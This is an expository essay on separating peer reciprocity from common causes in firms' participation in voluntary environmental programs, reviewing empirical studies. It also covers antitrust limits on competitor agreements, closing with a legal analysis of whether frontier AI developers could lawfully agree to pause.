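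## Separating reciprocity from shared pressure in participation data

Decisions to join a program are as hard to interpret as the Canadian banks' decisions to leave one. If most of an industry signs up in the same year, firms may be responding to one another or separately to a regulator, a scandal or a large customer. Either way, researchers will find that firms join more often where more of their peers have joined.

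Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this problem to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both, even after watching many more people in front of mirrors.

### Two industries with no peer influence

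Suppose a regulator threatens one large industry with new rules and leaves another alone. Each firm in the threatened industry joins a voluntary program with probability 0.6, and each firm in the other joins with probability 0.2. No firm knows or cares what any other firm does. A researcher who hasn't heard about the threat regresses joining on the participation rate in the firm's industry and gets a slope of

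$$\frac{0.6-0.2}{0.6-0.2} = 1$$

It looks as if firms copy one another perfectly.

The result doesn't depend on the numbers. Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, shows that regressing any outcome on its own group average always gives a slope of exactly one, because the average consists of the outcomes it is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this by leaving each firm out of its own peer average, but the threat still misleads them. Across many industries, half of them threatened, the slope for a firm with $m$ peers would be

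$$b = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.20/m}$$

Here 0.04 is the variance between industries in the probability of joining, and 0.20 is the average variance of joining within them. The slope is 0.17 with one peer, 0.67 with ten and 0.95 with a hundred. A researcher might conclude that peer influence is strongest in large industries, even though no industry has any peer influence.

Angrist finds a similar pattern among 1,589 students at Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random within groups of students with similar preferences. Students whose roommates earned grades one point higher earned grades 0.11 points higher. But a roommate's score on the SAT, an admissions test taken before the two met, made no difference. Angrist concludes that roommates' grades were similar because of conditions they shared, not because they influenced each other. That isn't certain, since a roommate's study habits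 could matter and SAT scores may measure those habits poorly. Still, random assignment only prevents similar students from choosing each other, so shared conditions such as a noisy corridor can still affect both roommates' grades.

### Manski's linear model

Economists call this the reflection problem, a term from Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, which came out in its final form in 1993. The standard linear version separates three reasons why firms in a group might behave alike. Let $y_{ig}$ be the percentage by which firm $i$ in industry $g$ cuts its emissions, and let $x_{ig}$ be a score for how modern its equipment is. Bars mark industry averages:

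$$y_{ig} = \alpha + \gamma x_{ig} + \beta \bar{y}_g + \delta \bar{x}_g + u_g + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of peers' behavior, which would be positive if firms reciprocate. The coefficient $\delta$ is the effect of peers' characteristics. For instance, a firm with modern rivals might cut more because it can hire engineers who already know the cleaner methods. The term $u_g$ captures common causes, such as a regulatory threat. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the effect of the firm's own equipment, and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ covers everything else particular to the firm.

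Suppose the researcher has somehow removed all common causes, so that $u_g$ is zero. Averaging the equation over a large industry and solving for the average cut gives

$$\bar{y}_g = \frac{\alpha + (\gamma+\delta)\,\bar{x}_g}{1-\beta}$$

The industry's average behavior therefore depends only on its average equipment. Putting this back into the first equation gives

$$y_{ig} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + \gamma x_{ig} + \frac{\delta+\beta\gamma}{1-\beta}\,\bar{x}_g + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

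The researcher can estimate $\gamma$ and the coefficient on $\bar{x}_g$, but that coefficient mixes $\beta$ with $\delta$. Suppose both estimates equal 1. Each firm might be cutting an extra half point for each point its peers cut, regardless of their equipment ($\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$), or it might be responding to its peers' equipment and not to their cuts ($\beta = 0$, $\delta = 1$). The data fit both explanations equally well, and more data wouldn't help, because average behavior never varies separately from average equipment.

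A nonzero coefficient would show that firms influence one another somehow, but only if there are no common causes. For example, if regulators mostly threaten industries with old equipment, the coefficient will also include part of the effect of the threat.

Even a reliable estimate of $\beta$ wouldn't establish reciprocity, because conformism, the pursuit of status and learning from others can all produce the same response to peers' behavior (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2019, *Peer Effects in Networks*). To tell motives apart, researchers need to look at more than who joined.

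### What each motive predicts

| Motive | Joining | Effort | When peers leave | When peers' shirking comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Joins if it expects comparable firms to do their share | Follows peers' effort | Does less, and may leave | Does less, even if nobody leaves |
| Free riding | Stays out, or joins if membership is cheap and useful | Little, whatever peers do | No change, unless the program would now fail without it | No change, unless it fears exposure too |
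| Imitation | Joins after similar or prominent firms do | Copies what it can see peers doing | Tends to leave too | Copies the shirking if it seems to pay |
| Search for regulatory relief | Joins if regulators watch it closely, whatever peers do | As much as regulators check | Stays while the relief lasts | No change, or more effort if regulators start checking |

Joining is the least informative of these, because all four motives can lead a firm to sign. Effort is more informative but harder to observe, and a common cause can raise or lower it across an industry.

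Imitation is the hardest motive to distinguish from reciprocity. A firm may copy its rivals because it assumes they know more and finds it expensive to work out the best policy itself. If those rivals shirked and their customers left, an imitating firm would have no reason to copy them, but a reciprocating firm would still hold back until they did their share.

The last column gives the best test, but it is imperfect because a scandal about shirking also brings inspectors and reporters, which might make even a reciprocating firm work harder. If members do less after an exposure despite this attention, that is good evidence that they respond to their peers. If they do the same as before, reciprocity and fear of scrutiny may have canceled each other out.

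### Designs that can help

One approach is to find an event that changes what some firms do without directly affecting their rivals. Suppose Ohio orders its chemical plants to cut emissions, and a researcher studies rival companies whose plants are all in Texas. If those companies then cut their own emissions, they may be reciprocating. But they may also have read the order as a sign that Texas or the federal government would act next. Competition could also hide reciprocity, because if the order makes Ohio's products more expensive, the Texas plants will gain sales and may pollute more.

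An experiment that Angrist describes shows how to measure such side effects. Crépon and colleagues varied the share of eligible job seekers who would get help with their search across 235 local labor markets in France, from none to all in steps of a quarter. The help harmed other job seekers' prospects, especially men's, presumably because people were competing for the same jobs. A regulator could likewise invite different shares of firms in different industries to join a program, then watch the firms it didn't invite. Those firms might still react to the invitations rather than to what the invited firms did.

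Overlapping peer groups offer another way around the reflection problem. Suppose a paint maker competes with a chemical company, which also competes with a fertilizer maker, but the paint and fertilizer makers have no direct connection. If the fertilizer maker's modern equipment leads it to cut emissions, the chemical company might respond, and the paint maker might then respond to the chemical company. The fertilizer maker's equipment can serve as an instrument for the chemical company's behavior, provided it affects the paint maker only through that behavior.

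This fails if the same regulator or campaign influences all three firms and puts the most pressure on those with old equipment. Researchers also have to know who each firm's peers are, and Manski proved that they can't infer this from behavior alone. Angrist's deeper objection is that a model of peer effects can perfectly fit the behavior of friends who have similar unobserved tastes but don't influence each other. Bramoullé and colleagues reply that this is a known special case, in which the apparent effects of peers' behavior and characteristics exactly cancel. Researchers can partly guard against it by checking that the fertilizer maker's equipment helps predict what the chemical company does, because in this special case it wouldn't.

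Shared pressure can lead firms to join a program at different times, so the order in which they join is not a reliable test of reciprocity. If a regulator warns an entire industry in January, large companies with environmental departments might join in March and small ones in September. The small companies would appear to be following the large ones, even if both were responding to the warning. Firms can also act on what they expect their rivals to do, so a firm that joins before its rivals may still be responding to them.

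Close shareholder votes on whether a company should join a program come nearer to an experiment. Companies where the proposal wins 51% of the vote should be much like those where it wins 49%, apart from the result, so a researcher can compare what the two groups' rivals do next. But such votes are rare, and companies with divided shareholders may be unusual. Managers who expect a narrow defeat might also lobby investors until the result changes, and the two groups would then no longer be alike. Rivals might also respond to news of the vote because they fear their own shareholders.

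Researchers can also try to measure the regulatory threat and adjust for it, but the measure has to be very accurate. In the earlier example, suppose a researcher labels industries as threatened or unthreatened and mislabels a quarter of each kind. With a hundred peers per firm, adjusting for the label lowers the slope only from 0.95 to 0.94, because each label still includes both threatened and unthreatened industries.

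### Metal finishers and the wastewater rule

*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) tries to separate the effect of threatened regulation from that of a voluntary program in metal finishing, an industry of mostly small firms that plate and coat metal parts. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on the industry's wastewater. At the end of 1997 the agency and several trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program, whose members promised to meet seven targets by 2002, including halving water use and cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90%, both from 1992 levels. The EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001 but exempted metal finishers in 2003, after finding that it would close half of the shops that do this work for other companies.

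The study covers 199 plants, 65 of which joined the program before 2000. It measures threat as the share of a plant's air emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. The rule was about water, but the same processes often pollute both air and water.

Belonging to the main trade association raised the probability of joining by 38 percentage points, the largest effect in the study. The association had helped to create the program and urged its members to join. Firms may have used it to assure one another that they would all take part, or it may simply have told them about the program. The evidence that the threat mattered was weaker. A plant whose emissions all came from covered chemicals was an estimated 14 points more likely to join than a plant with none, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among the 166 plants with emissions records from 1993, it was 20 points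 and significant. Past violations and penalties made no clear difference, although recent enforcement had made companies more likely to join 33/50.

Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 7% at members' plants and 56% at nonmembers' plants. Measured from 1996, the declines were 30% and 46%, so the raw comparison depends heavily on the starting year. A few very dirty plants outside the program also dominate the averages.

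To allow for self-selection, Brouhle and colleagues used each plant's predicted probability of joining instead of its actual membership. Their estimates for changes in the logarithm of total air emissions, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | 1995–96 to 1999–2000 | 1999–2000 to 2002–03 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the program | +1.93 (0.87) | −2.97 (0.83) | −1.34 (0.90) |
| Change in the share of emissions the rule would cover | +4.11 (0.48) | +2.01 (0.64) | +3.12 (0.50) |

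Over the whole period, the program had no significant effect. Members did worse than similar non-members at first and better later. The later estimate implies that joining cut a plant's emissions by 95%, which is hard to believe, so its direction is more credible than its size. The predictions also rely partly on how strict each state's environmental rules were, and strict rules could have lowered emissions without the program.

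The estimates for the threat are more precise. Over the whole period, a 10-point fall in the share of covered chemicals went with a 27% fall in total emissions, with similar results for members and non-members. Brouhle and colleagues take this as evidence that the threat led plants to pollute less. But they calculated the share from the same emissions they were trying to explain. If a plant releases 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 pounds of others, and halves the covered ones for any reason, such as losing a customer, its share falls from 50% to 33% and its total falls by 25%.

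As Brouhle and colleagues acknowledge, their measure also misses the threat that the whole industry faced. They suggest that members did more in the later years to persuade the EPA that it didn't need the stricter rule. Reciprocity could explain the same improvement. Most of the plants that joined after the program's first year did so in 2000 or later, and members could compare their performance with other participants' online, so a conditional cooperator would have had more fellow members and some evidence of their effort. Membership grew at almost the same time as the stricter rule was proposed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare members that faced the same rule but whose closest peers joined at different rates.

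## Whether firms join because their peers join

Several studies find that companies follow their rivals or neighbors on social and environmental matters. The strongest, which uses close shareholder votes, makes it fairly likely that companies influence one another. But no study separates reciprocity from other motives. Companies may follow rivals to keep customers and investors, because they have learned that a practice is profitable, or because they don't want to attract attention from regulators and activists by standing out. The evidence is weakest on joining voluntary programs, because the stronger studies measure emissions or ratings instead of membership.

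### Membership within a line of business

In their draft on Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger predicted whether a plant belonged to the program partly from the share of other plants in its sub-industry that belonged. An average plant had a 13% chance of belonging, while an otherwise average plant in a sub-industry where participation was one standard deviation higher had about a 33% chance. They suggest that other members may have pressured the plant's owner to join, or that something about the sub-industry may have made the program attractive to everyone in it.

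The count of peers is also a problem because it leaves out the plant itself but not the same company's other plants. Suppose one company owns 5 of the 20 plants in a sub-industry. When it joins, each of its plants gains four new members among its 19 "peers", so the share of peers that are members rises by 21 percentage points even though no rival has joined.

The result is significant only when the model accounts for whether the firm belonged to the program the year before and whether it belonged to the industry association before the program existed. Without the previous year's membership, the estimate is negative but not significant. The firm's own history predicted membership much better than its peers' behavior did. Belonging the previous year raised an average plant's chance of belonging from 1.7% to 91%.

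Studies of the EPA's programs provide less evidence about peer influence than one might expect. Videras and Alberini (2000), in *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, followed 218 large manufacturers from 1993 to 1998. Of these, 56% took part in 33/50, 34% in WasteWise and 31% in Green Lights, whose members agreed to install energy-efficient lighting. Companies with poor environmental records were more likely to join a program only if it covered heavily regulated pollutants, as 33/50 did. Makers of consumer goods were more likely to join WasteWise. Both findings are consistent with companies joining for their own benefit, but Videras and Alberini didn't include the number of rivals that had joined, so any influence from rivals would have been mixed in with general differences between industries.

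Moon and DeLeon (2007) argue in *Contexts and Corporate Voluntary Environmental Behaviors* that a company unsure of what to do may copy others that have succeeded, but they don't test this. Their data cover 393 large companies, 55 of which joined Green Lights between 1991 and 1994, and these early members had few predecessors to copy.

The study tested whether companies join to repair an image they share with their industry. Companies in industries with heavier environmental penalties were more likely to join. For industries with higher toxic emissions, the table shows a negative effect, but the text describes a positive one.

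Managers often describe imitating other companies. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, cite Bansal and Roth, who found that companies adopting greener practices commonly copied their peers. But Bansal and Roth also noted that companies operating close together usually faced the same regulations and social norms. Sharkey and Bromley also cite Kollman and Prakash, who found that industry associations and regional chambers of commerce influenced decisions to seek certification under standards such as ISO 14001. As with the metal finishers' association, these groups may have reassured companies about other members or just given them information.

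### Shared expectations about future rules

Companies that expect the same regulation can seem to match one another's efforts even when each is doing less because of the others. *Climate Change Adaptation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021) models a case in which this could happen. Companies in the model expect a carbon tax but disagree about how high it will be, because they disagree about how strongly carbon affects the climate. Their efforts to cut emissions are substitutes, meaning that a company has less reason to act when others do more.

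Suppose each company would cut 6 units on its own if it expected a low tax and 12 if it expected a high one. It then subtracts a fifth of its rivals' average cut. If all companies expect a low tax, each cuts 5 units (6 minus a fifth of 5). If they all later expect a high tax, each cuts 10. A researcher who saw every company double its cuts at the same time might conclude that they were reciprocating.

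To avoid this mistake, the researcher would have to know what each company expected. Among companies with the same expectations, those whose rivals cut more would cut less themselves, whereas conditional cooperators would cut more.

### Rivals with environmental ratings

Sharkey and Bromley studied an expansion in ratings coverage that companies hadn't chosen. KLD, which rated companies for socially responsible investors, began covering the 1,000 largest US public companies in one stock index in 2001 and the next 2,000 in 2003, selecting them by size rather than environmental record. Because of the expansion, some companies suddenly had many more rated rivals than others did.

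Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and compared each company's toxic emissions with its own emissions in other years. They treated companies as rivals if their annual filings described similar products. On average, when the share of rivals with a rating rose by one percentage point, a company's emissions were 6.6% lower the following year.

That estimate is too large to take literally, since it implies that a 10-point rise would halve a company's emissions and a 50-point rise would cut them by 97%. The method may partly explain this, because it uses the logarithm of emissions plus one pound. On that scale, a company that goes from 1,000 pounds to zero changes about ten times as much as one that goes from a million pounds to half a million. A few small polluters that stopped reporting any emissions could therefore have strongly affected the estimate.

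Sharkey and Bromley also couldn't control for each year separately, because KLD expanded its coverage in two particular years. They used a straight-line trend instead, so if something else lowered emissions in those years, their estimate might include its effect.

The differences between companies are more informative than the average:

| Company's own rating | Where emissions fell as more rivals received ratings |
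|---|---|
| Poor | Only in highly competitive or heavily regulated industries |
| Good, mixed or neutral | In every setting tested |
| None | Only in heavily regulated industries |

Rivalry could explain why poorly rated companies responded in competitive industries, where customers and investors can easily go elsewhere. It explains the unrated companies less well, since they responded to regulation but not to competition. They may have expected KLD to rate them soon, or worried that regulators would notice them once their rivals looked cleaner.

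Reciprocity does not explain the results well, because a company can learn little about its rivals' effort from a rating alone. When Sharkey and Bromley accounted for whether the rivals' emissions had fallen, the estimated effect of having rated rivals barely changed. The level of rivals' emissions in the previous year made no clear difference either.

Companies emitted less in years when their rivals' emissions fell. The reflection problem arises again here, and Sharkey and Bromley interpret the pattern as the result of common causes such as new technology or regulation. They acknowledge that, without random assignment of ratings or peers, they can't be certain that rated rivals caused any of the cuts.

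### Climate disclosures by a neighboring company

Peers can also be neighbors that sell different products. Cho, Kim and Yang (2021), in *Governance Externalities of Climate-Related Disclosures*, examined how a plant's greenhouse gas emissions changed after another company with a plant in the same county began publishing climate information. They used 6,304 yearly observations of US plants from 2010 to 2019. The emissions figures came from a federal program that requires large emitters to report their emissions, even if they publish no climate information themselves.

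Suppose company X has a plant in county A and starts publishing climate reports. Company Y doesn't publish any and has plants in counties A and C. Cho and colleagues compared Y's plant in county A with plants such as the one in county C, where no neighboring company had started publishing them. They left out X's plants, so the result couldn't reflect X's response to its own reports.

Emissions fell significantly at the plants with a neighbor that had started disclosing. Two studies that Cho and colleagues cite found that companies cut their own emissions by about 8% after governments required them to disclose. The effect on neighbors would presumably be smaller.

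Y might have been reciprocating, since Cho and colleagues found that companies also reduce their own emissions after they start publishing. But a company that wanted to match X's effort could have made cuts at any of its plants, and emissions at companies' other plants in unaffected counties didn't change.

The response was also stronger in counties with higher incomes and more education. Cho and colleagues think the reports drew residents' attention to emissions, and that residents and local activists then pressured every plant in the area. Privately owned companies cut emissions too, so pressure from the stock market can't be the only cause. On this account, X influenced Y by bringing local scrutiny to both of them, which is a peer effect even if Y didn't care how much X was doing.

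Another local change might have affected both companies. A newly elected politician, for example, might have persuaded X to publish and Y to pollute less. Emissions at the affected plants did not begin to diverge before the neighbor's first report, which makes a gradual cause less likely but does not rule out a politician who took office in the year of the report.

Companies may also copy each other's decisions to publish. Matsumoto, Serfling and Shaikh, cited by Cho and colleagues, found that companies respond to the disclosure choices of others nearby and attributed this to local investors. Wanting to satisfy the same investors as a neighbor is also different from wanting to match its contribution.

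### Close shareholder votes

The best evidence of peer influence comes from *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019). It compares the rivals of companies where shareholder proposals to do more on social or environmental matters narrowly passed with the rivals of companies where they narrowly failed. In May 2010, for instance, a proposal to reduce greenhouse gas emissions passed at the utility IDACORP with 51.2% of votes, while a proposal on carbon dioxide failed at the coal company Massey Energy with 45.6%.

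The 2017 working paper by Cao, Liang and Zhan, *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, covers 1,407 votes between 1997 and 2011 and 3,452 rivals of the companies that held them. The outcome is a score based on KLD's ratings for community relations, diversity, treatment of employees and the environment. The score can range from −4 to +4, but most companies are close to zero, and the standard deviation is 0.42.

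In the year after the vote, rivals of companies where a proposal narrowly passed scored 0.16 points higher than rivals of companies where one narrowly failed, or almost 40% of a standard deviation. Companies of similar size and value that weren't rivals showed no significant difference. Rivals also tended to respond on the subject of the proposal. After votes on environmental proposals, for example, only their environmental scores differed significantly.

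This design handles self-selection and shared pressure better than the other designs do. Cao and colleagues found no sign that companies had manipulated vote results around the 50% threshold, and the rivals of companies on either side of it were similar before the vote.

The sample is smaller than it looks, however. The main estimate relies on 135 votes within about 16 percentage points of the threshold, and the result holds when that range is halved. But few proposals passed. When Cao and colleagues checked whether the two groups of rivals had been alike beforehand, their comparisons near the threshold included between 620 and 853 observations of rivals on the passing side, or only about 20 to 30 votes at the average of 27 rivals per vote.

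The improvement in scores is also weak evidence of less pollution. KLD counted "strengths", such as recycling programs and environmental reports, separately from "concerns", such as hazardous waste and substantial emissions. Rivals gained strengths but didn't significantly reduce their concerns. Some of the new initiatives may have been useful, but a company could have improved its score this way while polluting as much as before.

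### Why rivals responded to the votes

Cao and colleagues prefer competition as the explanation in the published version. In the working paper, the effect appeared mainly among companies that sold very similar products and so faced the most competitive pressure. Around the date of the vote, rivals' share prices did 0.58% worse if the proposal passed than if it failed. In the working paper, Cao and colleagues attribute this to herding, in which companies copy others without knowing whether the practice suits them. In the published version, they find that share prices fell more at companies that would have more trouble catching up, and they treat the copying as a strategic response to a competitive threat.

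Rivals may also have learned that the proposals were profitable. Flammer's *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* used the same kind of close vote and found that adopting a proposal raised a company's own share price and improved its accounting results. A company that read about those gains would have a reason to copy the practice even if it had no interest in fairness.

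The results for alliance partners (companies that work together, for example through a joint venture) complicate the competitive explanation. Partners' scores rose by almost twice as much as competitors' scores, and their share prices did 1.17% better when the proposal passed than when it failed. Cao and colleagues suggest that partners share information and resources, which would help them choose profitable practices. Reciprocity is also plausible, since partners already depend on each other's effort, but the study cannot separate it from information sharing.

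Fear of standing out may also have contributed. Companies followed by more financial analysts responded more strongly, probably because their failings were easier to notice.

The votes weren't binding, and some companies didn't carry out the proposals their shareholders had approved. Comparing them with the companies that did comes closer to testing reciprocity, because rivals that were matching actual effort should have responded mainly to companies that acted. On one measure, rivals' scores rose by 0.17 points when the company carried out the proposal and by about 0.10 when it didn't. The difference is consistent with reciprocity, but it is significant only at the 10% level, and learning or competition would produce it too. The response to proposals that companies ignored is harder to explain as reciprocity, unless rivals expected those companies to act and hadn't yet found out that they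 wouldn't.

### When a connected company behaves badly

Most of these studies test whether companies do more when their peers do more. Conditional cooperators should also do less when their peers do less. *Social Networks and Corporate Environmental Policy* (2024) provides some evidence on this, using data on 1,400 large US companies and the personal connections among their directors from 2009 to 2019. Directors counted as connected if they had worked or studied together, sat on the same board, or been active in the same club or charity.

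Two companies' environmental policies were 2.8% more similar for each additional type of connection between them. That might be because directors befriend people who share their views, so the study also examined what happened after a director died. Two companies' policies diverged more after the death of a director who had connected them than after the death of one who hadn't. The death of a well-connected director may change a company in other ways, but at least neither company chose it.

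In the same study, a company's environmental rating tended to get worse when a connected company received minor negative coverage of its environmental conduct, and to improve when the coverage concerned something serious. The pattern was similar for environmental penalties, with companies improving after a connected company received a significant one.

A conditional cooperator would behave as in the first result after discovering that a peer was shirking. But an imitator would do the same if the peer seemed to go unpunished, and two companies with similar practices might also run into trouble at about the same time. The second result fits imitation better, because a practice that brings a large fine is no longer worth copying. Reciprocity could explain it only if companies took the punishment as a sign that others would now have to do their share.

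Fear of the regulator is a simpler explanation, and it doesn't require any personal connection. Sharkey and Bromley cite Shimshack and Ward's study of fines for water pollution. After regulators fined a few companies, pollution fell across the state by more than those companies could account for, because the fines had convinced other companies that the regulator was strict.

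## Antitrust limits on agreements among competitors to hold back

Munich Re cited antitrust risk when it left the insurers' climate alliance, and antitrust law was one reason the chemical association expelled nobody from Responsible Care in its first decade. Antitrust law (competition law, in Europe) is meant to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. It can conflict with conditional cooperation, because firms sometimes contribute to a common good by selling less or launching a product later. Customers lose something when companies agree to close plants or withhold a product, but not when a company opens its plant to inspectors from other companies.

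### The basic rule

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. A few kinds are illegal "per se", which means the court won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in this category, as the legal scholar Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* If ten firms agree to produce 10% less, customers pay more, just as if the firms had fixed the price.

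Antitrust law does not excuse an agreement to limit competition because it serves a good cause. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not justify their ban by claiming that competition was dangerous.

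In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. The most serious are restrictions "by object", which regulators can prohibit without proving any effect on the market. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agreement among Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter was a restriction by object, even though the industry had far too many slaughterhouses.

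EU law has an exception, in Article 101(3), for agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must go no further than necessary, and substantial competition must remain. Companies can use this exception to argue that an agreement helps the environment, a defense that US law doesn't clearly provide.

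### Standards, information and penalties

Antitrust law also limits the common standards, exchanges of information and penalties that voluntary programs rely on.

Courts generally judge standards under the rule of reason because a standard can help buyers compare products. But competitors may also use one to exclude a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a US fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its model code. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel conduit makers said plastic was a fire hazard, but in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them for packing the meeting.

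Competitors rarely get into legal trouble for sharing the lessons of an accident, but they can for sharing plans for prices, output or product launches. Rivals that know one another's plans can coordinate without promising anything. In the EU, a single meeting may be enough to violate antitrust rules, and the law presumes that a company that stays in the market uses what it learned there.

Penalties for companies that break an agreement raise the most difficult antitrust problems. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members designed dresses, organized a boycott of shops that sold copies of their designs and fined members that kept supplying those shops. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, rejecting the argument that copying justified the boycott. An association can often expel a member for breaking reasonable rules, but the legal risk grows if companies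 can't do business without belonging, which is also when expulsion is most effective as a punishment.

### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

Antitrust enforcers are suspicious of joint restraint partly because companies have used environmental cooperation to do less about pollution. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had shared patents on pollution controls royalty-free since 1955, supposedly to spread clean technology. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the controls, and to install them only on dates they had all accepted.

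According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices made by independent companies, and the carmakers fitted their own to 1966 models.

The department brought the case under the Sherman Act, but the companies settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license existing patents for free.

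The carmakers had a shared interest in moving slowly, because if one of them had shown that a cleaner engine was practical, regulators could have required it of all of them. Each could safely hold back as long as the others did, so by the government's account their reciprocity worked against the public.

The European Commission punished similar conduct in 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and on how far cars should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would aim to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

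The Commission treated this as a restriction by object on technical development, so it didn't have to prove that the cars would otherwise have been cleaner. It fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as standardizing the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank.

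### Washing machines, coal plants and chickens

Three European cases concerned agreements to do more for the public, and only one agreement was allowed. In the late 1990s, companies that sold more than 90% of Europe's washing machines agreed, through their association CECED, to stop making or importing the least efficient models, which made up about a tenth of sales. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because it would remove cheap machines from the market and raise some prices, but approved it under the exception now in Article 101(3).

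The main reason was that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on how they used the machine. The Commission also estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. Manufacturers would still compete on price and features.

In 2013, Dutch energy companies planned to close five coal plants from the 1980s as part of a national energy agreement. The plants made up about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The plan failed because the Dutch competition authority, ACM, estimated that the closures would cost electricity users €75 million a year and bring benefits from cleaner air worth only €30 million a year.

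ACM gave the companies' plan to close the plants no credit for reducing carbon dioxide, because the EU's trading system fixed the total number of emission permits and other companies could have used the ones the closed plants no longer needed. ACM concluded in an informal opinion that the agreement would be illegal, and the companies dropped it. The government then set minimum efficiency standards that forced the plants to close by 2017.

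The Chicken of Tomorrow was a plan by Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards by 2020. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, surveyed consumers and found that they would pay €0.82 more per kilo for the improvements, which would cost them €1.46. In 2015 it concluded that the plan would take away the cheaper chicken without enough benefit to consumers.

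The supermarkets then introduced their own standards. ACM reported in 2020 that the chicken they sold generally met higher welfare standards than the agreement would have required. Competition may have achieved more than cooperation would have, but an animal welfare group's campaign against cheap chicken was also putting pressure on all the supermarkets.

### The EU's 2023 guidelines

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors include a chapter on sustainability. They allow companies to count benefits to society, but only if the people who benefit largely overlap with the consumers who pay. Suppose buyers of washing machines pay €100 million more and save €60 million on electricity. If the same buyers also gain at least €40 million from cleaner air, the agreement can pass this part of the test. Gains to people who never buy a washing machine don't count. Companies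 must also be able to verify the benefits.

The guidelines offer a "soft safe harbor" for common standards, including agreements to phase out a harmful product. The process must be open to all competitors, outsiders must be free to ignore the standard, and members must be free to exceed it. Members may exchange only the sensitive information they need, and everyone must have fair access to the result. The standard must also either leave price and quality largely unaffected or involve companies with no more than 20% of the market. Failing a condition doesn't make a standard illegal, but its members have to defend it under the ordinary rules. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance first.

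### US actions against climate agreements

In November 2024, Texas and ten other US states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which own large stakes in competing coal companies. The states alleged that the three had used those stakes, and their membership of climate coalitions, to reduce coal production and raise energy prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal antitrust law, supported the states in May 2025. That August, a judge let most of the case go ahead after considering whether the allegations would break the law if true. The judge did not decide whether they were true.

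In the same month, the FTC closed an investigation into truck makers. In 2023 the companies had promised California that they would follow its emissions rules even if a court struck the rules down, and the state had given them more time and flexibility. The FTC was concerned that competitors had agreed to limit the supply of diesel trucks. Four large manufacturers and their association promised not to enforce the deal or make another like it. No court ruled on whether the deal was illegal, but a state regulator's involvement hadn't protected the companies from a federal investigation.

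### Could AI developers agree to pause?

A pause among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would be harder to defend than most of these agreements because its purpose would be to delay products that customers want. Felstead thinks a formal agreement could be illegal per se under US law, though a court might be more lenient with a closely monitored pause, since the harm from a dangerous model would fall largely on people who never bought it.

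The antitrust risk depends on how the agreement is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to reduce the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and highest if the companies contract with each other to do so. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

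Notification, verification and penalties would give each developer a reason to trust the others, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Private lawsuits make these agreements expensive, because a successful plaintiff can recover three times the damage. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month for AI services, and a court finds that a six-month pause made the services worth 10% less than they would have been. The damage would be $600 million, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

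A pause would have a better chance under European law, at least in principle. Developers could argue that the restriction was necessary, because a company that stopped alone would merely lose its place to a rival. The Dutch supermarkets could not argue this, because each could sell better chicken by itself. The people who bore the burden of a pause would also be among those who benefited, since nearly everyone would gain from avoiding a disaster.

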